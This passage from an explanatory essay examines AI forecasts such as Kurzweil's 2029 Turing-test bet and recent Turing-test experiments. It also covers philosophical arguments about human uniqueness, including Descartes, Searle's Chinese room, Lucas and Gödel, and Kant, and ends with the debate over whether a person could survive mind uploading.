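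Percentages of this kind don't measure skill very well, because a forecaster can raise them by adding safe predictions, such as that computers will get smaller. The decline between the two lists is more informative. The same author, in the same book, did much worse at twenty years than at ten, and the 1999 prediction for 2029 was made thirty years ahead.

### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's most important prediction has formal rules and a deadline. He has bet Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure:

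1. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may lie about themselves.
3. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human, and ranks all four from least to most human.
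4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the foils.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail a trial. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart, the computer would finish in the top two only half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. It also needs two judges to call it human, and suspicious judges sometimes mistake real people for machines. But Kurzweil can call for earlier sessions if he pays for them, and each session has at least three trials, so one unlucky result would not necessarily lose him the bet.

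As of October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's 2020 Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### What language models have passed

The best evidence so far comes from experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person.

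Some of the models received only brief instructions. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. A model that interrogators can't tell from a person should win about half its games.

| System | Games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
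| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen then ran a version with fifteen-minute games. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa, both with the persona, and 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so, as *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the drop from 73% to 59% came from the new model or the extra time.

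These results settle Turing's 1950 forecast, because GPT-4.5 won more than 30% of its five-minute games even without the persona. The results also show that the right prompt can make a model indistinguishable from a person in a short chat, though a researcher had to write that prompt. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the participants in these experiments were in the United States and wrote in English, and then reports a pass in Finnish.

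The bet is still open. Its interviews last eight times as long as the longer games, and its committee can choose judges who know how to catch a machine, which could matter a good deal. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few of them tried this. The students also did better than the online recruits, and LLaMa with the persona won only 45% of its games against the students.

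The experiments are even weaker evidence about intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain calculus, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA, which matches keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. The interrogators mostly judged style and personality, and a machine can fail the test by knowing too much. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". So if Kurzweil wins his bet, that alone won't show that machines can do everything people can, which he has sometimes said he expects in 2029.

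### When progress was faster than expected

Recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their median forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025.

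LEAP's experts were similarly surprised in spring 2026, when METR measured a time horizon close to their year-end forecast before the survey had closed. Forecasters who expect rapid progress can also underestimate it. METR's study of Anthropic pointed to more AI-driven acceleration than even Kokotajlo had thought likely.

These forecasts all concerned tests with clear answers, mostly in mathematics and software. They are good evidence that forecasters have underestimated progress on such tests. It is harder to say whether forecasters have also underestimated progress towards machines that can wire a house or run a department, since nobody has comparable measurements for those tasks.

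The AI Futures Project has also erred in the other direction. In February 2026 it graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a development expected two years after the scenario's publication in April 2025 would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. But by November the group put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, so the grade, which covered nine months of progress, had poorly predicted the nine months that followed.

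### What a failed forecast is evidence of

Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast of it whose date has passed was necessarily too early. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2150 may be much too late, but nobody can count that as an error until human-level AI exists. Many people nonetheless conclude from the early record that today's forecasts will fail too.

The failures also do little to decide between the dates now on offer. Suppose one person expects human-level AI in 2032 and another in 2100. Both would expect Good's forecast for 1978 and Simon's for 1980 to fail, so

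*P*(those failures, given arrival in 2032) = *P*(those failures, given arrival in 2100) = 1

The absence of human-level AI so far rules out arrival before now, but does not by itself favour arrival in the distant future over the near future. That absence is equally likely on either hypothesis, and evidence that is equally likely on two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged.

A forecaster's poor record matters more to someone who believes a date because of who gave it than to someone with other reasons for believing it. Anyone who accepted 2029 on Kurzweil's authority should trust that date less after seeing the volunteers' grades and move towards the date the other evidence suggests, which could be later or earlier.

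Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 may be too early if forecasters like him tend to be optimistic. In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that groups selected for optimism give median dates about two decades too early, and that predictions volunteered in public are earlier than survey answers by less than another decade. Correcting for both would move Kurzweil's date to around 2050 or a little later. The size of the correction is a guess, though, and it was made before some AI advances came sooner than forecasters expected.

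The record is most useful when a new forecast reuses a premise that has already failed. Moravec's 1978 forecast assumed that intelligent software would be ready when the hardware was, so its failure is evidence against new forecasts that allow no time for developing software. Many early researchers also believed that a machine able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought, but the machine that was eventually built could only play chess. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy". Forecasters who extrapolate from software tasks to all human work are reasoning in a similar way, and they need a reason to think the inference will be right this time. They have a better reason than their predecessors did, because a single language model can do many kinds of task, but still few physical or social ones.

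Critics can challenge a forecast before its date has passed by examining the methods it relies on. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the methods that AI researchers were then using, and Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had to study how the programs worked, which takes more effort than listing failed forecasts.

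In other cases a poor record should mainly make a forecast less certain, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend. Experts tend to predict badly without feedback, and forecasters of human-level AI get none until it exists. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2030 and 2040, with 10% on either side. If similar forecasters often miss by a decade or more in both directions, it might be reasonable to put 20% before 2030 and 30% after 2040. For someone counting on AI by 2040, this lowers the chance from 90% to 70%, but it also doubles the chance that AI arrives before 2030.

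Forecasts for future dates can't be scored yet, and many won't have a clear score even when the date comes. Suppose one forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 30%, and an observer starts out trusting them equally. If SAR doesn't arrive, they will have given that outcome 40% and 70%, so the observer's trust should shift to 36% for the first and 64% for the second. If it does arrive, the observer's trust should shift to 67% and 33%. Either result would be some evidence about whom to trust, but settling the matter would take several such forecasts.

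## The argument that machines will end human uniqueness

The argument that machines will end human uniqueness has two premises. The first is a forecast that machines will match or exceed humans in every intellectual ability. The second is that humans are unique only because nothing else has these abilities. René Descartes believed something close to the second premise but rejected the forecast. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave two signs by which anyone could still tell them from real people.

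Descartes thought two signs would distinguish a machine from a human. The first was language. He thought a craftsman could build a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out in pain when somebody touched it in the right place, but it could never arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was general reason. A machine might do some things better than any human but would fail at others, because each of its parts suited it to one kind of action, while people can use reason in any situation. To cope with life as a person does, it would need a separate mechanism for each situation, and Descartes thought nobody could in practice fit enough of them into one machine.

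Language models undercut this argument, because a single network can explain tax law and write a sonnet although nobody built a mechanism for either. No machine yet copes with all the situations of life, but Descartes's reason for thinking none ever could was wrong. He treated the two signs as evidence of an immaterial soul, so someone can stop relying on the signs and still believe in the soul. Later defenders of human uniqueness have often done something similar.

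### From Copernicus to the computer

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Freud attributed the third blow to his own psychoanalysis, which taught that people are not in charge of their own minds.

The historian Bruce Mazlish argued, first in a 1967 article and then in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), that people had imagined sharp breaks between themselves and the physical world, between themselves and animals, and between their reason and the irrational parts of their minds. Science had closed these three. A fourth remained, between humans and machines, and Mazlish thought people would have to give it up too, because the same scientific concepts explain humans and machines and because humans have evolved together with their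 tools.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar argument in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), comparing Alan Turing to Copernicus. He says computers have ended the human monopoly on processing information and acting on it successfully. But he thinks computers succeed without intelligence at tasks for which people need it, so humans could lose that monopoly and still be the only intelligent ones.

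One can argue by induction from the list of blows that the claim to special intelligence will probably fail, because every earlier claim to a special position has failed. After three failures in three cases, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next claim fails.

Freud chose his three examples because each was a claim that had failed. Suppose people have made twenty claims about what sets humans apart, and eight have failed. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 9/22, or 41%, chance that the next claim will fail. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, which ended the belief that only humans make tools. But humans are still the only animals that cook, write or build telescopes, and lists of humiliations leave these claims out.

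The blows also have little in common. Copernicus changed the Earth's place in the universe and Darwin changed the account of human ancestry, but neither took away a human ability. Copernicus may not have demoted humans at all. The historian of ideas Dennis Danielson has argued that medieval writers considered the centre of the universe its lowest and dirtiest place, so moving the Earth away from it was arguably a promotion.

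The record of claims that no machine would ever do some particular thing is better evidence for this argument. Many of these claims have failed, including ones about chess, Go and open-ended conversation, which is a fair reason to expect more to fail. The failures are weaker evidence against claims that no machine will be conscious. A machine can refute a claim about chess by winning, but no one has a test for consciousness that all sides accept, so claims about it have had no chance to fail.

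Induction has also led people to underestimate machines. In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that many people doubted machines could think because they had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to the tiny memories of machines at the time.

### Skill, understanding and Gödel's theorem

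Some philosophers reject the forecast on principle. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced nurse, for example, can see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. A program that works from stated facts has to select the ones that matter in the present case. To do that, it needs further facts about relevance, and then more facts about when those apply. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out and others fade.

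Dreyfus's argument was a good one against the programs of the time, which consisted of explicit facts and rules, but it is weaker against networks that learn from examples. He acknowledged the difference in a new edition of his book in 1992, but doubted that such networks would generalise as people do unless they had human-like bodies and needs. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text alone, perhaps partly because the people who wrote the text had bodies. Physical skill is still a serious problem for machines, so Dreyfus may yet be right about that. But engineers can give a machine a body and let it practise, so his argument is a better reason to expect human-level machine intelligence later than to expect that it will never arrive.

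John Searle's objection is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he gave this thought experiment, known as the Chinese room:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols.
2. People outside pass in questions. By following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's.
3. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese.
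4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand. The best reply, developed by the philosopher David Cole and others, is that the man's rule-following might produce a second mind with its own beliefs. When he truthfully says that he understands no Chinese, he speaks only for himself. This blocks the step from 3 to 4, because the man isn't in a position to know whether a second mind understands, though it doesn't establish that such a mind exists.

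Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so he could accept a forecast of HLMI in 2042 without changing his view. HLMI concerns only what machines can do. He rejects the forecast in the uniqueness argument only if "intellectual ability" includes understanding. On his view, programs alone don't threaten human uniqueness, but another kind of machine might, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine and allowed that people might one day build a different machine that understands.

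The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that minds are not machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Kurt Gödel had shown that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list, one can construct a true sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that a machine's mathematical output corresponds to some such system, that a human mathematician can see that its *G* is true, and that the mathematician can therefore always do something the machine cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and that ordinary understanding also depends on them.

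Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak point in 1960. What the mathematician can prove is

if *F* is consistent, then *G*

and *F* can prove this as well. To get ahead of the machine, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody could be sure of that for a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes accept axioms that turn out to contradict each other. A machine that is allowed to be wrong now and then can assert sentences it hasn't proved, just as they do. Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he observed that nobody had shown human minds to be free of Gödel's limits.

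Lucas argued that a machine could never see the truth of its own Gödel sentence, not that it couldn't prove hard theorems, so machines' recent success in mathematics doesn't refute him. But his argument does little to defend human uniqueness, because a machine with this limit could still do every job and win every prize.

### When the mark moves

The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked around 1970 that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People who name an ability that sets humans apart often choose another when a machine acquires it. Sometimes they do this to evade the argument, and sometimes because they have learned that the first ability was a bad choice.

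Chess is the clearest case of people learning from a machine's success. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, when the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he said he now realised that chess did not require thought. Such a change of view can be rational, even though it may look like a sore loser's reaction.

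Suppose that in 1980 someone gives a future chess machine a 10% chance of having general intelligence. They think it has a 90% chance of beating the champion if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, a victory raises the 10% to 67%. They then learn that the machine won by examining some 200 million positions a second, and decide that a machine without general intelligence had an 80% chance of winning, not 5%. With that correction, the victory raises the probability only to 11%, because a win is almost as likely without general intelligence as with it.

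Changing the standard for intelligence is more suspicious when the new standard would disqualify people too. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin's complaint that people dismiss each advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, although humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. It is also suspicious when someone never says in advance what would change their mind. Hofstadter passes this test. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he now expected machines to eclipse humans.

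Conversation is a harder case than chess, because both the machines and the judges change. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen's first account of their experiments, argues that success depends on people's changing ideas of humans and machines. It quotes Brian Christian, a writer who once took part in a Turing test as one of the humans. He thought the year after a machine first passed would deserve the most attention, because people would have learned to be better friends, teachers and artists. Judges who stop relying on small talk and slang are learning how reliable those were as evidence. But they can't keep adapting this way forever if machines come to match everything a person can express in text.

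People have long treated creativity as a mark of human uniqueness. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody foresees all the consequences of an instruction. His reply is stronger for trained networks, because their makers don't know in detail how the networks produce a poem.

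Many people still believe that creativity is inherently human. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) discusses the beliefs that only humans are creative and that creativity is the essence of being human, which psychologists call anthropocentric creativity beliefs. People who hold these beliefs most firmly react most negatively to creative work made with AI.

People seem to object to AI writing for reasons other than its quality. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it, apparently in part because they thought it less authentic. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, some participants first read about the impressive mental or emotional abilities of machines, but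 this did not reliably reduce the penalty. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) gave identical public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Those who believed that an AI system had written the slogans found evaluating them less meaningful.

People may care about where a work comes from as well as how good it is. Buyers have long paid more for an original painting than for a perfect forgery, so this standard was not invented to keep machines out. However much AI improves, a machine's poem will not be the work of a human. But this is true by definition, and it doesn't show that human poets have an ability that machines lack. It is a reason to expect that people will keep buying poems written by humans.

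Many people would now say that consciousness is what really sets humans apart. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks would be to be that person. But people have more than behaviour to go on when they judge whether others think, because they share a biology and an ancestry with each other that they don't share with machines.

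Consciousness may distinguish humans from computers, but dogs are very probably conscious too. Dogs lack general reason, but computers may soon have it. A defender of human uniqueness could therefore argue that only humans have both consciousness and general reason. This argument would still hold if machines became superintelligent, provided they were not conscious.

### What people do when they read about AI

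One of the objections Turing listed in 1950, which he called "heads in the sand", was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. He thought that few people stated this openly but that it influenced many, especially intellectuals, who value the power of thought most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not bother to refute the objection, but wrote that consolation would be more appropriate and suggested seeking it in the transmigration of souls.

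The objection fails logically, because an unpleasant consequence is not evidence that a claim is false. But Turing also guessed at people's motives for making it, and psychologists have tested a similar claim. In five studies with a total of 5,111 participants, Santoro and Monin (2023) examined whether news about AI changes what people think is essential to being human.

Santoro and Monin asked about 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each of twenty attributes. Participants rated humans higher on all twenty, narrowly on attributes such as logic, memory and language, and by a wide margin on others such as humour, morality, love and holding beliefs. They called the first group "shared" and the second "distinctive". In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about trees, and then rated how essential each attribute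 was to being human.

Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. They did not rate the shared ones lower, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would. Later studies tested whether the effect came from treating a nonhuman thing as human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the same effect.

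The main experiment had about 400 readers in each group, which is usually enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the rise could be real but small. The question is also slightly ambiguous, because "essential to being human" can mean important in a human life or what sets humans apart. People who have just read about AI may be more likely to take it the second way, and could then rate love higher without having changed their minds. As Santoro and Monin point out, the participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. People who use such models every day may respond differently.

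A later study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the finding about shared attributes. It reports three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, 240 participants rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Psychologists call these abilities collectively "agency".

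| What participants had read | Average rating of agency |
|---|---|
| Robots such as ChatGPT have reached a remarkable level of agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still have very little agency | 5.20 |

The top group scored 0.46 standard deviations below the group that read nothing and 0.59 below the bottom group. Psychologists would call these medium-sized effects. In the second experiment, with 350 people, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.42 points, and ratings of feelings and desires hardly differed.

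Xu and colleagues conclude that people play down agency to protect their sense that humans are distinctive. They suggest that earlier researchers missed this by asking about things machines have long done, such as computing and detecting sounds. This explains only part of the disagreement, since Santoro and Monin's shared list also included language, logic and communication.

The scale may explain more of the shift in ratings. A participant who learns that robots can plan may start to see planning as essential to robots, and so move towards the robot end of the scale, while still thinking it just as essential to humans as before. The feeling of threat accounted for only about a fifth of the shift in the second experiment (0.08 of 0.42 points). When Xu and colleagues manipulated threat directly in the third experiment, ratings of agency moved by 0.21 points.

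Other experiments have looked at how machines affect the way people treat each other. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that participants who encountered machines with social and emotional abilities attributed a humanlike mind to the machines, then judged real people to be less human and treated them worse. The effect reversed when a robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, according to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*. Perhaps people group themselves with a machine only when it resembles them, and otherwise contrast themselves with it.

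All of these experiments measure what people say shortly after reading or watching something. They give Turing's suspicion some support, since people seem to emphasise whatever machines lack. But a belief held for self-serving reasons can still be true, and love may really be more essential to human life than logic.

### Worth without uniqueness

If machines match every human ability, it follows at most that humans are no longer unique in their abilities. The conclusion that humans would then matter less also requires the premise that their worth depends on being unique or being the best.

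There are good reasons to reject the idea that human life would be worth less if humans were no longer uniquely intelligent. Discovering an equally intelligent species on another planet would not make murder on Earth any less wrong. Most people already know others who are better than they are at everything they do, and few conclude that their own lives are worth less.

Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that persons have dignity, a worth that nothing can replace, whereas things have a price. He based dignity on the capacity to act on moral reasons, so a machine with that capacity would have it too. This wouldn't diminish human dignity, which doesn't depend on surpassing other beings. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia pose a harder problem for the account, because they can't act on moral reasons.

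Religious accounts avoid the difficulty because they do not base human dignity on ability. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God. It holds that skills and achievements do not add to this worth, and that unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering have it in full. The note warns that people who equate human intelligence with AI may come to value each other only for the work they can do.

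The same note also claims that AI has the ability to perform tasks but "not the ability to think". It says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships, moral judgement and openness to truth, while the Turing test examines only the performance of particular tasks. Part of this argument depends on the state of technology, since the Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which allows that it might one day. But the note also says that AI is fundamentally confined to a logical and mathematical framework, which sounds permanent.

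The claim about worth doesn't depend on the claim about thinking. Even if a machine did think, a Catholic could still hold that an unconscious patient has full dignity. There is some tension, because the note also calls intelligence an essential aspect of how humans are made in God's image, and one could ask whether a thinking machine shared in that image. Turing answered a related objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and God gave souls only to humans. He said the objection limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit.

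Pope Leo XIV has made this subject central to his teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, and he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, quotes him at the launch as saying that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". He added that they also transcend any technical simulation because they are called to a life of relationship and self-giving, a claim that doesn't depend on any forecast of what machines will be able to do.

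People who don't believe in God need another basis for human worth if they want it to include everyone. They can assert that all human beings have equal dignity, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. The philosopher Peter Singer objects that preferring one's own species is arbitrary in the same way as preferring one's own race. This is a serious objection to denying moral standing to animals or conscious machines, but a weaker one to human worth, because people can extend concern to other beings without withdrawing it from any human.

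### Successors and mergers

Hans Moravec accepts that machines will surpass humans and welcomes it. In *Mind Children* he describes intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which will inherit its culture and carry it further than biological people could. Parents don't usually feel diminished when their children outdo them. In the later *Robot* (1999), he expects humans to retire comfortably on the wealth that robot-run companies produce.

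Moravec's comparison of machines to children assumes that they will be alike in the ways that matter to parents. Parents can expect their children to have experiences, share some of their values and, with luck, look after them. If Searle is right and the machines understand nothing, a civilisation of them might achieve a great deal with nobody to enjoy it. If they are conscious but indifferent to people, humanity may not survive long in its retirement. Moravec's attitude makes most sense for someone who cares more about the survival of knowledge and culture than about that of human beings.

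Kurzweil answers that people will merge with the machines rather than compete with them. In 2005 he argued that the resulting intelligence will still be human because it will have grown out of human civilisation, and that the human species' defining trait is its drive to go beyond its limits. This changes the criterion for human uniqueness again, and the new criterion is convenient because every advance in AI then confirms that humans are unique.

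If people merge with machines and extend their minds millions of times over by 2045, as Kurzweil now predicts, their brains will supply less than a millionth of the total computation. Calling the combined mind human is reasonable if the standard is its history, but less so if the standard is where the thinking happens. Machines would also still outdo anyone who declines to merge or can't afford to.

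### What a date adds

One version of the argument uses no forecast at all:

1. A machine could have every human intellectual ability.
2. If something that isn't human could have an ability, the ability does not belong to humans by nature alone.
3. Therefore no intellectual ability belongs to humans by nature alone.

A person can accept premise 1, that human-level machine intelligence is possible, whether they expect it in 2030, in the year 3000 or never. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1747) that people are themselves machines, and thought that an ingenious craftsman might one day build a machine that talked. If the brain is a physical object whose workings other materials could reproduce, premise 1 is very plausible. Someone who rejects it has to believe in an immaterial soul, or in something like Penrose's uncomputable physics.

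The argument that machines will end human uniqueness would apply equally to intelligent beings on another planet. Kant speculated about such beings in 1755 without concluding that their existence would diminish humans. Few people have found the mere possibility of such beings upsetting, which suggests that AI's presence is what troubles them.

Timing matters to the claim that humans are in fact the only beings with these abilities, because that claim is still true but could become false. The argument requires machines to match every intellectual ability, so the relevant date is when they match the last one. None of the main forecasts gives that date, because HLMI includes physical work, which the argument doesn't need. The expert panel's version of AGI leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, such as consoling a friend.

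The date also determines which generations are affected. If machines match every intellectual ability in the 2030s, people now at university will spend most of their careers among them, after being taught to take pride in what the machines do better. If this happens in the 2090s, schools and employers will have had decades to teach and reward other things.

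## The argument that a person could survive as a machine

People who expect machines to surpass them may hope to become machines themselves. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) complains that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He proposes moving a person's mind out of the brain and into a computer. The person survives only if the resulting program has a mind and is the same person.

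### The robot surgeon

Moravec's operation goes roughly like this:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts it until its signals match the real ones almost perfectly.
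3. The patient gets a button. While the patient presses it, electrodes feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain in place of the layer's own. The patient should notice no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes up in a new body of any style, colour and material.

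The button cannot show whether the patient remains conscious, though it makes the operation sound safe. If the program's signals match the tissue's, the rest of the brain will behave as it would have with the tissue, and the patient will report no difference even if the operation were slowly destroying their consciousness.

### A person as a pattern

Moravec's earlier essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) contrasted two views of what a person is. Body identity, as he called it, defines a person as the stuff of a particular body. Patternism, which he called pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". A patternist does not need the slow surgery, because a machine could scan the whole brain at once and quickly build the new person.

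Kurzweil, who calls himself a patternist in *The Singularity Is Near*, bases his argument on the fact that bodies replace their matter. In *Who am I?* (2002), he writes that even neurons exchange their molecules within weeks, so he is made of completely different stuff than he was a month ago. He argues that only the pattern persists, like the shape water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream.

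He overstates the biology, because most neurons keep the same DNA for life, but enough of the body's matter is replaced that a person can hardly be one particular collection of atoms. This refutes a view that perhaps nobody holds, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) remarks in *Mind Uploading*. A dog also survives the replacement of its matter, and few people conclude that it could live on in a computer. Living things may persist because they keep rebuilding themselves. If so, the turnover of matter fits the view that people are organisms as well as it fits patternism.

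Another argument, from the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, is that when a deaf person receives a cochlear implant, a small part of that person already works as a technological pattern. This is true, but the implant supplies signals to a living brain. Someone can accept an artificial ear or heart and still think that replacing the whole brain would be fatal.

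Kurzweil himself doubts that a copy would be him. Suppose technicians scan him in his sleep, build a copy and tell him in the morning that they no longer need his old body. He says he "may beg to differ". He might not even know that the copy existed, so it can't be him. His reasoning then takes him somewhere he doesn't want to go:

1. A copy made while he is alive is not him.
2. So if someone copies him and then destroys the original, that is the end of him.
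3. Gradual replacement has the same result as copying and destroying, with a new Kurzweil and no old one. So it is the end of him too.
4. But his body is replacing its matter all the time. So he must be constantly coming to an end.

Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved. Step 3 is the weakest, because two processes can have the same result without preserving the same things. For example, a house rebuilt room by room over a century is still the same house, but a replica built next door is a different house, even if the original is then demolished.

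### Two copies

Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain, destroys it, and runs the resulting program in two robots, one in Berlin and one in Cairo. Call Anna A and the robots B and C. If continuing someone's pattern is enough to be that person, then

B = A and C = A, therefore B = C

But B and C are different people. They see different streets, and someone could destroy one while the other carried on. So at least one of them isn't Anna, and since each is related to her in exactly the same way, it seems neither is. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, adds that a clinic would do the same thing to Anna's brain if it made only one copy. If she doesn't survive the double upload, it is hard to see how she could survive a single one.

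Moravec answers by comparing a person to a message, which is still one message no matter how many books it is printed in. He thinks B and C are at first the same person, so destroying one of them immediately would kill nobody. If they live apart for a year, they become two people, and destroying either would be murder.

Philosophers would say that Moravec treats Anna as a type rather than a token. The word "the" is one type, and each appearance of it on this page is a token. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading preserves only the type and loses the token, but thinks it may still be worthwhile. Anna might disagree, because she probably fears losing the particular person lying on the table. Moravec's account of how copies separate also has a problem. After a year in Berlin, B differs from the Anna who entered the clinic about as much as B differs from C. If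 that much difference makes C someone else, then B is no longer Anna either, and ordinary people become someone else every year or so.

A simpler reply is to add a no-branching condition, so that a later person is Anna if she continues Anna's psychology and nobody else does. This removes the contradiction, but it makes Anna's survival in Berlin depend on what a technician does in Cairo. Worse, as Olson points out, if a scanner reads Anna's brain without harming it and a computer runs the copy, two people continue her psychology, so neither is Anna, and a painless scan has ended her existence. For all anyone knows, this could already be happening to people.

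Robert Nozick's theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) avoids that result. He held that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being that continues them best, provided it is close enough and nothing ties with it. He imagined that three of the twenty members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, fled to Istanbul and kept meeting there. The three would be the Vienna Circle if all the others had died, but if nine others had kept meeting in America, the American group would have the better claim. On this theory, an unharmed Anna continues herself better than any computer does, so the upload is Anna only if her brain is gone.

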